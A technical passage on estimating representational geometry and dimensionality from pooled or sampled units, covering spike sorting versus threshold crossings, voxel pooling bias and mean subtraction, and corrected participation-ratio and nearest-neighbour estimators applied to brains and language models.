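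Pooling largely preserves geometry even when the neurons sharing a channel are uncorrelated, which is surprising because each pooled response is then flatter than those of its neurons and may resemble none of them. The squared distance between two pooled patterns equals the squared distance between the neural patterns plus a cross term for every two neurons that share a channel. When the neurons are uncorrelated, these cross terms are positive about as often as they are negative, so they largely cancel when summed across 200 channels. When the neurons are positively correlated, the cross terms enlarge every distance by roughly the same factor, which the rescaling removes. Only strong anticorrelation seriously distorts the geometry, and Trautmann and colleagues did not observe it among neighbouring neurons in their recordings from monkey motor cortex.

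Some of those recordings came from Neuropixels probes, whose recording sites are so close together that a neuron usually appears on several of them, which makes sorting more reliable. When the investigators summed random groups of one to four sorted neurons, the population's path through activation space changed little. Using the probe's unsorted channels distorted the path more, but still modestly. Because neighbouring sites detect the same neurons, the probe's 384 channels supply fewer than 384 independent sums. Spreading the same number of electrodes through more tissue would probably give a better estimate of the geometry but would make sorting less reliable.

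### Three motor-cortex studies without spike sorting

Small distortions could still overturn a scientific conclusion. Trautmann and colleagues therefore repeated the analyses of three published studies of monkeys reaching for targets, replacing the sorted neurons with threshold crossings. They tried several thresholds, set as multiples of the root-mean-square (RMS) voltage on each channel. A threshold of −3.5 times the RMS voltage admits more small spikes than one of −4.5 times.

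In 2014, Ames and colleagues asked whether motor cortex must pass through a particular preparatory state before a reach. They measured the distance between the population's paths on trials with and without time to prepare, and concluded that the cortex can bypass that state. Distances from unsorted data supported the same conclusion at the 5% significance level. So did distances from data manipulated in two harsher ways, by randomly recombining the sorted neurons or by keeping only the spikes that sorting had discarded.

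Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012) found that population activity rotates during a reach. This result seemed more vulnerable to pooling, because neurons that oscillate out of step could cancel when an electrode adds their signals. But the plane that best showed the rotation captured 23% of the variance in the sorted data, and 23%, 23% and 21% in the unsorted data at thresholds of −3.5, −4.0 and −4.5.

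Kaufman and colleagues (2014) asked why activity in motor cortex can change so much before a movement without moving the arm. They proposed that preparatory activity stays in "output-null" directions, along which the effects of different neurons on the muscles cancel, and out of the "output-potent" directions that drive movement. To test this, they reduced the activity to six dimensions, three output-null and three output-potent, and calculated the ratio of the variance in the two sets during preparation. A ratio of 1 would mean equal variance. This reanalysis gave the weakest results of the three reanalyses.

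| Data | Effect size (null to potent variance) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted neurons | 5.6 | 0.021 |
| Threshold −3.5 | 3.84 | 0.048 |
| Threshold −4.0 | 2.01 | 0.269 |
| Threshold −4.5 | 1.93 | 0.554 |

Even the p-value of 0.048 depends on first removing noisy or weakly responding channels; without that step, it was 0.065. When Trautmann and colleagues restricted the test to the steady activity that follows the initial response to the target, the p-value was 0.042 at the −4.0 threshold and 0.119 at the −4.5 threshold. They count the study as a successful replication and expect that more channels would settle the matter. It would be fairer to say that the effect was in the same direction but smaller, and that its significance is uncertain.

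However, mixing may not be the main cause of the loss. With a stricter threshold, each channel includes fewer neurons and is closer to a single cell, but the effect was weakest at the strictest threshold. This pattern fits a shortage of spikes better than it fits damage from mixing neurons.

In all three comparisons, the sorted and unsorted data came from the same electrodes. Agreement between them shows that pooling caused little distortion in the geometry of the neurons those electrodes could detect, but it doesn't establish that those neurons are representative of the rest of the brain area.

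### Distortion and the complexity of the task

The reanalysed tasks were simple. Roughly 10 to 15 dimensions capture 90% of the variation in trial-averaged motor-cortex activity during reaches in a plane, and each array pair supplied up to 192 channels. To estimate what would happen in harder tasks, Trautmann and colleagues used the theory of random projections of smooth manifolds, which predicts

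$$\varepsilon^2\;\propto\;\frac1q\,\ln\frac{CT}{\tau} .$$

Here $q$ is the number of channels, $C$ is the number of task conditions, such as reach targets, and $T$ is the duration of the one path through activation space that each condition produces. The correlation time $\tau$ is roughly how long a path takes to bend appreciably. The total length of the paths in correlation times is therefore $CT/\tau$, which plays the role of the manifold volume in the rule that Lahiri and colleagues fitted to their simulations.

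Distortion grows slowly with the number of conditions because it depends on that number only through a logarithm. If each path lasts ten correlation times, going from 8 conditions to 108 raises $\ln(CT/\tau)$ from 4.4 to 7.0 and increases the distortion by about 26%. Using about 60% more channels would offset this increase.

Trautmann and colleagues tested the prediction on real recordings by analysing subsets with different numbers of conditions and different durations. Within each data set, squared distortion rose linearly with $\frac1q\ln(CT/\tau)$, as it did in simulations matched to the data. The slopes and intercepts differed between data sets, partly because of hash unrelated to the sorted neurons. The ratio of signal variance to the variance of this noise was 1.9 in the data from Ames and colleagues and 1.3 in those from Kaufman and colleagues, and distortion was higher where the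 ratio was lower. The Neuropixels line was steeper because each electrode picked up more neurons. The law is useful for planning changes to an experiment, but in a new brain area the experimenter would have to measure the slope first.

### Weights that are never negative

The law fits electrode data even though the theory behind it assumes zero-mean weights. Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *When do measured representational distances reflect the neural representational geometry?*, derived how positive weights affect distances. Their result explains why electrode measurements can preserve the geometry despite positive weights, while voxel measurements usually can't.

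Suppose every weight is an independent draw from one distribution with mean $\mathrm E(w)$ and variance $\mathrm{Var}(w)$. If two activation vectors differ by $\Delta$, a channel's readings again differ by $\sum_u w_u\Delta_u$. Over repeated draws of the weights, this difference has mean $\mathrm E(w)\sum_u\Delta_u$. Its variance is $\mathrm{Var}(w)\|\Delta\|^2$, because the weights are independent. The expected square of any random quantity is its variance plus its squared mean, which gives

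$$\mathrm E\Big[\Big(\sum_u w_u\Delta_u\Big)^2\Big]=\mathrm{Var}(w)\,\|\Delta\|^2+\mathrm E(w)^2\Big(\sum_u\Delta_u\Big)^2 .$$

The first term is the true squared distance, up to a scale factor that is the same for every pair. The second depends only on the difference in total activity between the two inputs. It disappears if the weights have mean zero or if all inputs produce the same total activity. Otherwise it is a bias that adding channels does not remove.

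If the weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution and the negative ones are set to zero, their mean is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.399$ and their variance is $\frac12-\frac1{2\pi}\approx0.341$. In the two-unit layer, inputs 1 and 2 have a squared distance of 50 and equal total activity, so a channel's expected squared difference is $0.341\cdot50\approx17.0$. Inputs 1 and 4 have a squared distance of 25, but their totals differ by 5, so the expected squared difference is $0.341\cdot25+0.159\cdot25=12.5$, where 0.159 is the squared mean of the weights. The ratio of the true squared distances is 2, but the ratio of the expected measured ones is about 1.4.

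Larger populations make the bias much worse. The extreme case is a difference in which all $m$ units change by the same amount, so that $\Delta$ lies along the population-mean direction. Then $(\sum_u\Delta_u)^2=m\|\Delta\|^2$, and the measured squared distance is too large, relative to that of a difference with no change in total activity, by a factor of

$$1+\frac{m\,\mathrm E(w)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(w)} .$$

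For 1,024 neurons and the weights above, this is about 480 for squared distances, or about 22 for distances. Changes that all the neurons share add up in a channel, while increases in some neurons mostly cancel decreases in others.

The same formula gives a much larger distortion for voxels than for electrodes. If each neuron is included in a channel independently, and a channel contains $k$ neurons on average out of a much larger population, pooling inflates squared distances along the population mean by a factor close to $k+1$. For an electrode that picks up three neurons, the factor is about four. For a voxel with 100,000 neurons, it would be about 100,000, and the measured geometry would reflect little besides overall activity.

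### Subtracting the mean across channels

Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte show that subtracting each input's average reading across all channels from its individual readings removes this bias in expectation.

To see why it works, write channel $c$'s reading as $r_c=\sum_u w_{cu}y_u$. The average reading is $\bar r=\sum_u\bar w_u y_u$, where $\bar w_u$ is the average weight of unit $u$ over the channels. The corrected reading is therefore

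$$r_c-\bar r=\sum_u\,(w_{cu}-\bar w_u)\,y_u .$$

This is exactly the reading that a channel with weights $w_{cu}-\bar w_u$ would have produced. These new weights average to zero over the channels for every unit, so their expected value is zero and the bias term vanishes. Their variance is $(1-1/q)\,\mathrm{Var}(w)$, slightly below the original because the average includes the weight itself. Averaged over channels, the expected squared distance becomes

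$$\frac{q-1}{q}\,\mathrm{Var}(w)\,\|\Delta\|^2 ,$$

which is the true value times a constant.

Subtracting the mean preserves differences in overall activity because the weights are independent, so total weight varies from channel to channel. If every channel had the same total weight, a change shared by all neurons would raise every reading equally, and the subtraction would delete it. For the 1,024 neurons above, a channel's total weight averages about 409, with a standard deviation of about 19. If every neuron's activity rises by 1, the readings rise by about 409 on average, with a standard deviation of about 19 across channels. Subtracting the mean removes the 409 and leaves the scatter of 19. A difference of the same length in any other direction also produces a typical reading of about 19, so a difference in the population mean is weighted correctly relative to other differences.

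The recovery in this example is also sensitive to noise. The geometry is preserved in variations of 19 on top of a shared change of 409, so independent noise of 5% of the shared change would be as large as the signal.

Many fMRI researchers already subtract the mean, though not as a deliberate correction, because they use the correlation distance (one minus the correlation), which Mehta and Bonner also applied to image networks. Computing it involves subtracting each pattern's mean and dividing by the pattern's standard deviation. The correlation distance is proportional to the squared distance between the resulting patterns. Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte argue that it succeeds in fMRI because of the subtraction and that the division does harm.

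Dividing by the standard deviation discards the strength of a pattern. After subtracting the mean, readings of (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) become (−1, 0, 1) and (−2, 0, 2), which are a squared distance of 2 apart. But their correlation is 1, so their correlation distance is 0. The division can also create distances. If two stimuli evoke no response in a region, the recorded patterns are only noise, so their correlation is near 0 and their correlation distance is near 1, even though the activity can't be used to distinguish the stimuli. Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte recommend subtracting the mean and then using the squared Euclidean distance, or a version of it that accounts for noise.

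### Simulated neurons and voxels

To check the theory, Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte generated 100 activity patterns from a mixture of normal distributions in five dimensions and randomly rotated them into a space of 1,024 simulated neurons. On average, the population-mean direction accounted for 25% of the variance. With its variance inflated by a factor of 480, that direction would account for more than 99% of the expected squared distance.

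They then measured the same patterns in several ways, varying the number of channels. One set of channels had zero-mean normal weights. A second set imitated voxels, using the non-negative weights described above on either all the neurons or a random 10% of them. Using only 10% lowers the inflation factor to about 70. In a third set, each channel measured one randomly chosen neuron. They scored each method by the Pearson correlation between the true and measured tables of squared distances, averaged over many simulated geometries.

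| Measurement | Raw distances | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-mean random weights | Accurate | Almost unchanged |
| Random single neurons | Accurate | Slightly worse |
| Non-negative weights | Poor at any number of channels | Accurate |

After subtraction, 50 channels were enough for a high correlation under every model, and Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte suggest about 100 for good estimates from random projections or randomly sampled neurons. Dividing by the standard deviation as well made the scores markedly worse for all three kinds of measurement. The comparison's target was the squared Euclidean distance between neural patterns, which favours a measure of the same type. Someone interested only in the directions of the patterns might still prefer to normalise.

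The researchers also checked whether the correction removed real differences in overall activity. When they removed the population mean from the true patterns too, the corrected voxel distances matched the distances between those patterns less well than before. The correction had therefore kept these differences, as the theory predicts.

The paper also revisits a 2008 study by Kriegeskorte and colleagues that found similar geometries for 92 object images in monkeys and humans. The match was puzzling because the monkey data came from 674 individually recorded cells and the human data from fMRI. Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte constructed a population of 1,000 artificial neurons from the monkey distances and measured it with simulated voxels. The correlation distances between voxel patterns resembled the human data, but the raw distances did not match the neural geometry.

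This explanation of the match is plausible, but the simulation is a weaker test of it than it appears. The constructed patterns all had the same total activity, and the theory predicts no distortion in that case, so the investigators added a random mean to each pattern by hand. The simulation therefore shows that subtraction can undo a distortion of this form, but not how large the distortion is in a real brain.

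### Failures of pooling

eLife's editors judged the paper's contribution important and its evidence solid, but wanted more simulations in which the assumptions fail. eLife's reviewers were more specific. Two of them doubted that voxel weights are independent, because the limited resolution of the scanner and the layout of blood vessels make neighbouring voxels respond to the same neurons. One also questioned the treatment of noise as a separate problem. Investigators can remove the upward bias that noise gives to distances by comparing independent repetitions, but averaging has already shrunk most directions of the geometry, and noise can bury what remains. The same reviewer warned that subtracting the mean may erase a real effect, such as a rise in firing throughout a region when an animal is aroused. With independent weights the effect would survive in the scatter between channels. The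 more alike the channels' total weights are, the less of it survives.

The most serious difficulty is that the brain often places similar neurons together. In primary visual cortex, neurons that prefer the same edge orientation form columns less than a millimetre wide, while stimulus position is mapped across the whole area. A voxel averages over many columns, so it loses most of the orientation signal but keeps much of the position signal.

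An example with four neurons and two voxels reproduces the problem. One voxel sums the activity of neurons 1 and 2, and the other sums the activity of neurons 3 and 4. A coarse difference between two inputs, $(1,1,-1,-1)$, changes the readings by 2 and −2. A fine difference, $(1,-1,1,-1)$, has the same length but changes neither reading. Both differences sum to zero, so subtracting the mean has no effect. Correcting such distortion requires a model of how the code is arranged in space, which is often part of what the investigator is trying to learn.

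According to Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte, clustering at a single scale can help preserve geometry. If neurons form small groups with similar preferences and the groups lie in random order, a voxel averages over a few groups rather than thousands of unrelated neurons. Less of the signal then cancels, and the groups take the place of individual neurons in the theory.

fMRI can miss information that neurons carry. In *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI*, Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015) compared fMRI with single-neuron recordings, both from face-responsive regions of the macaque brain. They could readily decode the direction a face was looking from the fMRI patterns, but not its identity, although the neurons represented it. They attributed the difference to how each variable is arranged in the tissue. Discover magazine concluded that failing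 to find a code with fMRI doesn't mean the code is absent. Two faces that are close together in the fMRI geometry may therefore be far apart in the neural geometry.

Recording single neurons does not protect against biased sampling. An array placed over a patch of cortex whose neurons share a preference can miss distinctions that the rest of the area encodes. Trautmann and colleagues note that this bias affects sorted and unsorted data alike, and that low-variance signals may have larger relative errors than dominant ones. Their motor-cortex results therefore may not hold in sensory areas, where activity may have many more dimensions and sharper bends.

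### Average pooling in artificial networks

Researchers who study artificial networks often pool activations too. A layer of an image network typically has the same set of units at every position on a grid, and a language model has the same set at every token. Averaging each unit over the positions or tokens gives one short vector per input. With $s$ positions and $q$ units at each, this turns $m=sq$ activations into $q$ readings, and every weight is either $1/s$ or 0.

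These weights meet none of the conditions for unbiased random pooling, since they are neither independent nor zero on average. Subtracting the mean over the $q$ readings does not fix this. The weights in each reading sum to 1, so if all activations rise by the same amount, every reading rises by that amount too, and the subtraction erases the change. Using the correlation distance on average-pooled activations makes this subtraction implicitly. The centring step in linear CKA does not cause this problem, because it subtracts means taken over inputs, which does not change distances.

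Because the weights are fixed, one can say exactly what pooling keeps. Let $\Delta_{tc}$ be the difference between two inputs in unit $c$ at position $t$, and let $\bar\Delta_c$ be its average over positions. Then

$$\sum_{t,c}\Delta_{tc}^2=s\sum_c\bar\Delta_c^2+\sum_{t,c}\big(\Delta_{tc}-\bar\Delta_c\big)^2 .$$

The left side is the full squared distance, the sum $\sum_c\bar\Delta_c^2$ is the pooled squared distance, and the last term is the part that pooling discards. Suppose a unit has activations of 5 and 0 at two positions for one image, and 0 and 5 for another. The images are 7.07 apart in the full layer, but both have a pooled value of 2.5. The unit's differences at the two positions are perfectly anticorrelated, so they cancel when pooled, as they would in an electrode channel.

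Pooling distorts the geometry when it removes a larger fraction of the distance for some pairs than for others. If a unit's differences have equal variance at every position and correlation $\rho$ between positions, pooling over $s$ positions keeps an expected fraction $[1+(s-1)\rho]/s$ of its squared distance. On a 7 by 7 grid, a unit that responds to the overall scene, with $\rho=0.9$, keeps 90%, while one that responds to small details in unrelated places, with $\rho=0$, keeps 2%. The pooled geometry would therefore overweight the scene about 44-fold relative to the details, much as a voxel overweights position relative to orientation.

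Whether this counts as an error depends on what the investigator wants to measure. The full distance is large even when an object has only moved a few positions, and many investigators would rather ignore such shifts. Some image classifiers also average over positions before the final decision. The pooled vector is then a layer of the network, so an investigator studying that layer has nothing to recover.

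When the target is the full layer, investigators can check the pooled distances directly by dividing $s\sum_c\bar\Delta_c^2$ by the full squared distance for a sample of input pairs. If the ratio is nearly constant, average pooling has preserved the geometry up to scale. If the ratio is high for pairs that differ in overall scene and low for pairs that differ in detail, the pooled distances mainly reflect differences in scene, regardless of how many units the layer has.

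## Can dimensionality be estimated from few or mixed units?

The usual estimate of how many dimensions the responses occupy is too low when units or inputs are few, even though a single number ought to be easier to recover from a partial recording than a whole table of distances. Superposition lowers the estimate in a similar way.

### Global and local dimensionality

"Dimensionality" can mean either local (intrinsic) dimensionality or the participation ratio, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose a layer's 100 units respond to a rotating object's angle $\theta$ with $\cos\theta$, $\sin\theta$, $\cos2\theta$, $\sin2\theta$ and so on up to $\cos50\theta$ and $\sin50\theta$. As the object rotates, it traces a closed curve in activation space. The angle alone fixes a position on this curve, so the local dimensionality is 1. Over a full turn, all 100 units have the same variance and no two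 are correlated, so the participation ratio is 100.

The participation ratio can also be lower than the intrinsic dimensionality. A cloud with a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along each of ten others has an intrinsic dimensionality of 11 but a participation ratio of only 1.2.

The participation ratio measures global dimensionality, which is relevant to how well a linear readout can separate categories. Chun and colleagues cite earlier work in which, for a participation ratio of N, the N largest principal axes typically explained 70–80% of the variance. Local dimensionality is closer to the number of things that can vary independently near one input.

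### Too few inputs or too few units

An experimenter shows $P$ inputs and records $Q$ units, out of far more possible inputs and units. Computing the participation ratio directly from this sample gives, according to Chun and colleagues, approximately

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}}\;\approx\;\frac1P+\frac1Q+\frac1\gamma ,$$

where $\gamma$ is the participation ratio for unlimited inputs and units. Resistors in parallel combine by the same rule. If the true value is 100 and the experimenter has 200 inputs and 50 units, the right side is $0.005+0.02+0.01=0.035$, so the measured value is about 29.

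The smallest of the three numbers affects the estimate most. Doubling the inputs to 400 raises the estimate to only 31, while doubling the units to 100 raises it to 40. The original sample would also understate differences between brain regions. A region with a true value of 1,000 would get an estimate of 38, so a tenfold difference between two regions would look like a difference of about a third.

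The source of these terms is easier to see without the centring step and with activations scaled so that every input has a similarity of 1 with itself, averaged over units. The reciprocal of the participation ratio is then the average squared similarity over all pairs of inputs. With unlimited inputs and units, this average is $1/\gamma$. In a sample of $P$ inputs, $P$ of the $P^2$ pairs match an input with itself, and their similarities of 1 add $1/P$ to the average. Similarities between different inputs also have random errors, typically about $1/\sqrt Q$ in either direction, because each is an average over only $Q$ units, as in a random projection. Squaring makes these errors positive, so they add about $1/Q$ to the average instead of cancelling.

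The law assumes that $P$, $Q$ and $\gamma$ are large, that all inputs evoke responses of similar overall strength, and that all units are about equally active. Otherwise the first two terms become $1/(P\psi)$ and $1/(Q\tilde\psi)$, where $\psi$ and $\tilde\psi$ are the effective fractions of inputs and units with strong responses. If half of the 50 units are silent, $\tilde\psi$ is 0.5 and the reading falls to 18. Solving the simple law for $\gamma$ would then give 33 instead of 100.

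### Averaging over distinct inputs and units

Chun and colleagues' correction doesn't require $\psi$ or $\tilde\psi$. Write $\Phi_{i\alpha}$ for the activation of unit $\alpha$ on input $i$. Without centring, the participation ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\big\langle \Phi_{i\alpha}^2\,\Phi_{j\beta}^2\big\rangle}{\big\langle \Phi_{i\alpha}\Phi_{j\alpha}\Phi_{i\beta}\Phi_{j\beta}\big\rangle},$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over all inputs $i,j$ and all units $\alpha,\beta$. Each term in the denominator comes from choosing two rows and two columns of the data table and multiplying the four activations at the corners of the rectangle. If the two rows are the same, the product is $\Phi_{i\alpha}^2\Phi_{i\beta}^2$, which is never negative. The same happens if the two columns coincide. These collapsed rectangles are what add $1/P$ and $1/Q$.

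The corrected estimator restricts the averages in its numerator and denominator to terms with $i\ne j$ and $\alpha\ne\beta$. If the experimenter drew the inputs and units independently at random, each remaining product has the same expected value as in the infinite population, so both averages are unbiased.

The plain and corrected formulas give very different results for a table of random +1s and −1s. The true dimensionality is unlimited because every unit is independent of the others. With 200 inputs and 50 units, the plain formula gives about 40. In the corrected formula, the products over genuine rectangles are equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the denominator is close to zero. The corrected estimate is therefore huge, or negative if the denominator falls below zero.

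Subtracting each unit's mean over inputs adds terms with up to four different inputs. With $v^{\alpha\beta}_{ijlr}=\Phi_{i\alpha}\Phi_{j\alpha}\Phi_{l\beta}\Phi_{r\beta}$, the full estimator is

$$\hat\gamma=\frac{\langle v^{\alpha\beta}_{iijj}\rangle-2\langle v^{\alpha\beta}_{iijl}\rangle+\langle v^{\alpha\beta}_{ijlr}\rangle}{\langle v^{\alpha\beta}_{ijij}\rangle-2\langle v^{\alpha\beta}_{ijjl}\rangle+\langle v^{\alpha\beta}_{ijlr}\rangle},$$

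where different letters always stand for different inputs or units. It needs at least four inputs and two units. The documentation for the software, PyPI's *Sample-size invariant measure of dimensionality*, tells users not to centre the data beforehand, because a mean taken over the sample makes every row depend on all the others. The computation takes about as long as the plain one, because the program sums over everything and then subtracts the collapsed terms.

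A small bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. The estimator also assumes that units are sampled at random, but real probes often record from one patch or depth of cortex. Chun and colleagues suggest weighting the units to compensate. If a recording contains too many neurons that prefer vertical edges, for instance, each of them would count for less. This helps only if the investigator knows how preferences are distributed in the whole region.

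### Noise

Noise biases the participation ratio upwards. Suppose responses have a variance of 1 along each of 10 axes in a layer of 1,000 units, and measurement adds independent noise with a variance of 0.01 to every unit. The total variance doubles from 10 to 20 but the sum of squared eigenvalues barely changes, so the participation ratio rises from 10 to about 39.

If the investigator can present every input twice, the estimator can multiply readings from the two trials instead of squaring one reading. For example, if the true activation is 3 and the noise is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the squared readings are 16 and 4, which average to 10. The product of readings from two independent trials averages to the correct value, 9. Chun and colleagues replace each product of four activations with $\Phi^{(1)}_{i\alpha}\Phi^{(2)}_{j\alpha}\Phi^{(1)}_{l\beta}\Phi^{(2)}_{r\beta}$, where the superscripts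 number the trials. This handles both additive and multiplicative noise.

The formula does not remove noise that persists across trials, such as a slow drift in the recording. It also seems not to remove noise that two units share within a trial, although Chun and colleagues do not list this exception. In the denominator $l=i$, so the formula multiplies the readings of units $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for input $i$ from the same trial. If the units fluctuate together, as neurons often do, the denominator would be too large and the estimate too low.

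The same problem can arise in artificial networks, even without a measuring instrument. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) estimates the participation ratio of a transformer's average token representations, each taken over a limited number of contexts. Variation between contexts leaves noise in these averages, and the variance of that noise differed by a factor of 700 between networks trained from different random starts. Better models' representations vary more with context, so their averages are noisier and can appear higher-dimensional for that reason alone. To correct for this, the paper uses an approach similar to the two-trial method, splitting the contexts into halves and computing the participation ratio from the covariance between the two sets of averages.

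### Results on simulated, brain and language-model data

In simulations, Chun and colleagues recovered the true dimensionality over a wide range of $P$ and $Q$, with a slight bias only when $P$ or $Q$ was very small.

The true dimensionality of brain recordings is unknown, so they drew random subsets of inputs or units from four data sets and checked how the estimates changed with subset size. All four used natural images.

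| Recording | What counts as a unit | Random draws |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse primary visual cortex, calcium imaging | Imaged region of interest | 50 |
| Macaque inferior temporal cortex, electrodes | Spike-sorted unit | 500 |
| Macaque area V4, electrodes | Electrode | 250 |
| Human inferior temporal cortex, fMRI | Voxel | 50 |

The fully corrected estimate changed least with sample size in every data set. The estimate corrected only for inputs was nearly constant as the number of inputs changed but still rose with the number of units, and the reverse was true when only units were corrected for. The uncorrected estimate depended on both numbers and had the largest bias.

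An estimate that is stable across subsets of units can still be wrong, because every subset shares any sampling bias in the full recording. When the units are electrodes or voxels, the estimate also settles on the dimensionality of the pooled signals. In Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte's simulation, non-negative voxel weights put nearly all the expected squared distance between five-dimensional patterns along one direction. Because the correction accounts for having few channels but not for biased weights, the corrected participation ratio of the raw voxel readings would be about 1 however many voxels one added.

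Chun and colleagues also tested Meta's language model Llama 3. They gave it 483 sentences in each of nine languages, including English, Korean and Kazakh, and recorded 4,096 activations for the last token of each sentence. They had every unit but few inputs. As expected, correcting for inputs worked as well as the full correction, while correcting for units alone did no better than the plain formula.

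They then repeated the analysis with 48 sentences per language. A centred cloud of 48 points spans at most 47 dimensions, so the plain estimate can't exceed 47 however many dimensions the layer uses. It was far too low throughout, but it still broadly showed dimensionality rising towards the middle of the network and then falling. The corrected estimates revealed finer differences between layers that the limit had hidden.

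### Nearest-neighbour methods

Most estimators of intrinsic dimensionality use distances between neighbouring points. The best known is TwoNN, from *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018), which uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours.

Suppose the points around a given one are evenly spread over $d$ dimensions. Draw a ball around it that just reaches the second-nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside. A ball with a radius $\mu$ times smaller has $\mu^{-d}$ of the volume, so this is the probability that the second neighbour is more than $\mu$ times as far away as the first. The distribution function of the ratio is therefore

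$$F(\mu)=1-\mu^{-d},\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=-\frac{\ln\big(1-F(\mu)\big)}{\ln\mu}.$$

The result does not depend on the density of the points. To estimate $d$, one computes the ratio for every point, sorts the ratios to estimate $F$, plots $-\ln(1-F)$ against $\ln\mu$, and takes the slope of the line. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) also gives a quicker version that uses the median ratio, $d=\ln2/\ln\mu_{\text{median}}$. The second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first on a curve, but only 3.5% farther in 20 dimensions and 0.7% farther in 100.

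In principle, mixing units has little effect on this method. A linear map may stretch a flat patch of points more in some directions than in others, but the points remain evenly spread, and the patch keeps its dimensionality as long as the map doesn't collapse any direction within it. The distribution of ratios is then unchanged. The method would still estimate our closed curve as one-dimensional from a handful of random sums, although the curve's participation ratio would fall from 100 to less than the number of sums.

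TwoNN fails in high dimensions because its derivation requires the density to be nearly constant out to the second neighbour, and no realistic sample is dense enough for that. In a 20-dimensional cube, a regular grid of 10,000 points has gaps of 63% of the cube's width, so even the nearest neighbour isn't local. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) found TwoNN among the best of the methods that assume locally flat data, but *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that TwoNN and a related maximum-likelihood method increasingly underestimate the true dimensionality as it grows.

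Noise raises the estimate because it spreads points in every direction at short range. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, reduced this sensitivity with Gride, which compares the distances to farther neighbours, such as the second and fourth. Chun and colleagues instead adapt the participation ratio. They compute the corrected ratio for the points within a chosen radius of each point, average the results, and shrink the radius until the smallest ball holds four points.

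They tested this on simulated units that respond with $\sin(x\cdot w+b)$ to a $d$-dimensional input $x$, where $w$ and $b$ are random for each unit. With noise added at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 3.3, the local estimate approached the true $d$ as the radius shrank. TwoNN's estimate was far too high, and the uncorrected local ratio was too low because small balls contain few points. On recordings from macaque primary visual cortex, the local estimate was again much smaller than TwoNN's. The true dimensionality of those recordings is unknown, but the simulation suggests that noise inflated TwoNN's estimate.

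### Intrinsic dimension across language-model layers

Researchers have applied nearest-neighbour methods to many language models and have usually obtained low estimates of dimensionality. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that TwoNN estimates peaked at about 19–22 in all six models tested, although layer widths ranged from 768 to 2,048 units. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025), estimates were mostly between 5 and 38 for models with layers of 768 to 4,096 units. If these estimates were right, a layer would use only 1–3% of its dimensions locally.

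TwoNN estimates for network representations are probably too low, because the method tends to underestimate high intrinsic dimensions. Many researchers accept this and interpret only how the estimates change across layers, where they typically rise and then fall. Schulte and Rügamer argue that even this pattern can't reflect intrinsic dimension. Almost every component of a network is Lipschitz, which means that it can increase the distance between two points by at most some fixed factor. Such a map can fold or flatten a surface, but it can't turn a line into a filled plane, so intrinsic dimension can't increase from one layer to the next. Yet when Schulte and Rügamer gave 10,000 prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, the Gride estimates rose, especially in the early layers. Estimates also rose in image networks, even within a single category of images.

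The theorem describes distances shrinking to zero, whereas the estimators work at the spacing of the sample. A layer can therefore raise the estimate without creating a new direction, by stretching one in which the points previously differed by less than this spacing. Such a rise may reflect a real change in the arrangement of the points, but "intrinsic dimension" is the wrong name for what changed. The objection does not apply to the participation ratio, because a layer can bend a line through many directions, as in the example of the rotating object. Chun and colleagues' peak in the middle of Llama 3 therefore does not conflict with the theorem.

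The choice of inputs can affect the estimate as much as the choice of layer. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, found that nouns seemed to have a higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B. Their 10,000 noun samples contained more than 2,600 different words, but the preposition samples contained only about 43. When they used 25 words from each class, with 400 samples of each word, prepositions had the higher intrinsic dimension.

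This happens because samples of the same word in different contexts cluster together. With $N$ samples of $n$ words, each word has $N/n$ samples. If this is more than the number of neighbours $k$ that the estimator uses, all the neighbours can be samples of the same word, and the estimate describes how context changes that word's representation. Otherwise the neighbourhood includes other words, and the estimate describes how the vocabulary is arranged. The switch begins at $n=N/k$, which is 78 words for the $k=128$ that Osman and colleagues used in the comparison. The first comparison was therefore between the arrangement of nouns and the variation within individual prepositions.

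Osman and colleagues tested the formula on eleven data sets, containing between 1 and 10,000 different nouns, at six values of $k$ from 16 to 512. The switch occurred where they predicted in all eight models, and a second estimator reproduced it in Qwen3-8B. In early and middle layers, nearly all of a sample's closest neighbours were instances of the same word, but this fraction fell to 0.2–0.4 in the final layers for the most varied data. The peak in the middle layers appeared on both sides of the switch, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of word choice. A second, sharper peak near the output appeared only in data sets at the switch, and they dismiss it as an artefact.

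These estimates can be informative even if they get the number of dimensions wrong. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) treated the tokens of a single prompt as the cloud of points. The estimate rose when they shuffled the tokens, and it correlated strongly with the text's average surprisal under the model. *Less is More* (2025) found that local dimension varies between regions of a model's activation space, and a single average per layer doesn't show this variation.

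*Intention Collapse* (2026) uses TwoNN to check trends in the participation ratio, because its models have many more units than the study has examples. Agreement between the two would be reassuring but hard to interpret, since TwoNN is a local measure, the participation ratio is a global one, and either can change without the other. Correcting the participation ratio for the number of examples would address the problem more directly.

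### Dimensionality under superposition

Under superposition, we may want to estimate the participation ratio of the $n$ features, $\mathrm{PR}(z)$, instead of that of the $m$ units. If the mixing is random, a law closely resembling the one for small samples holds.

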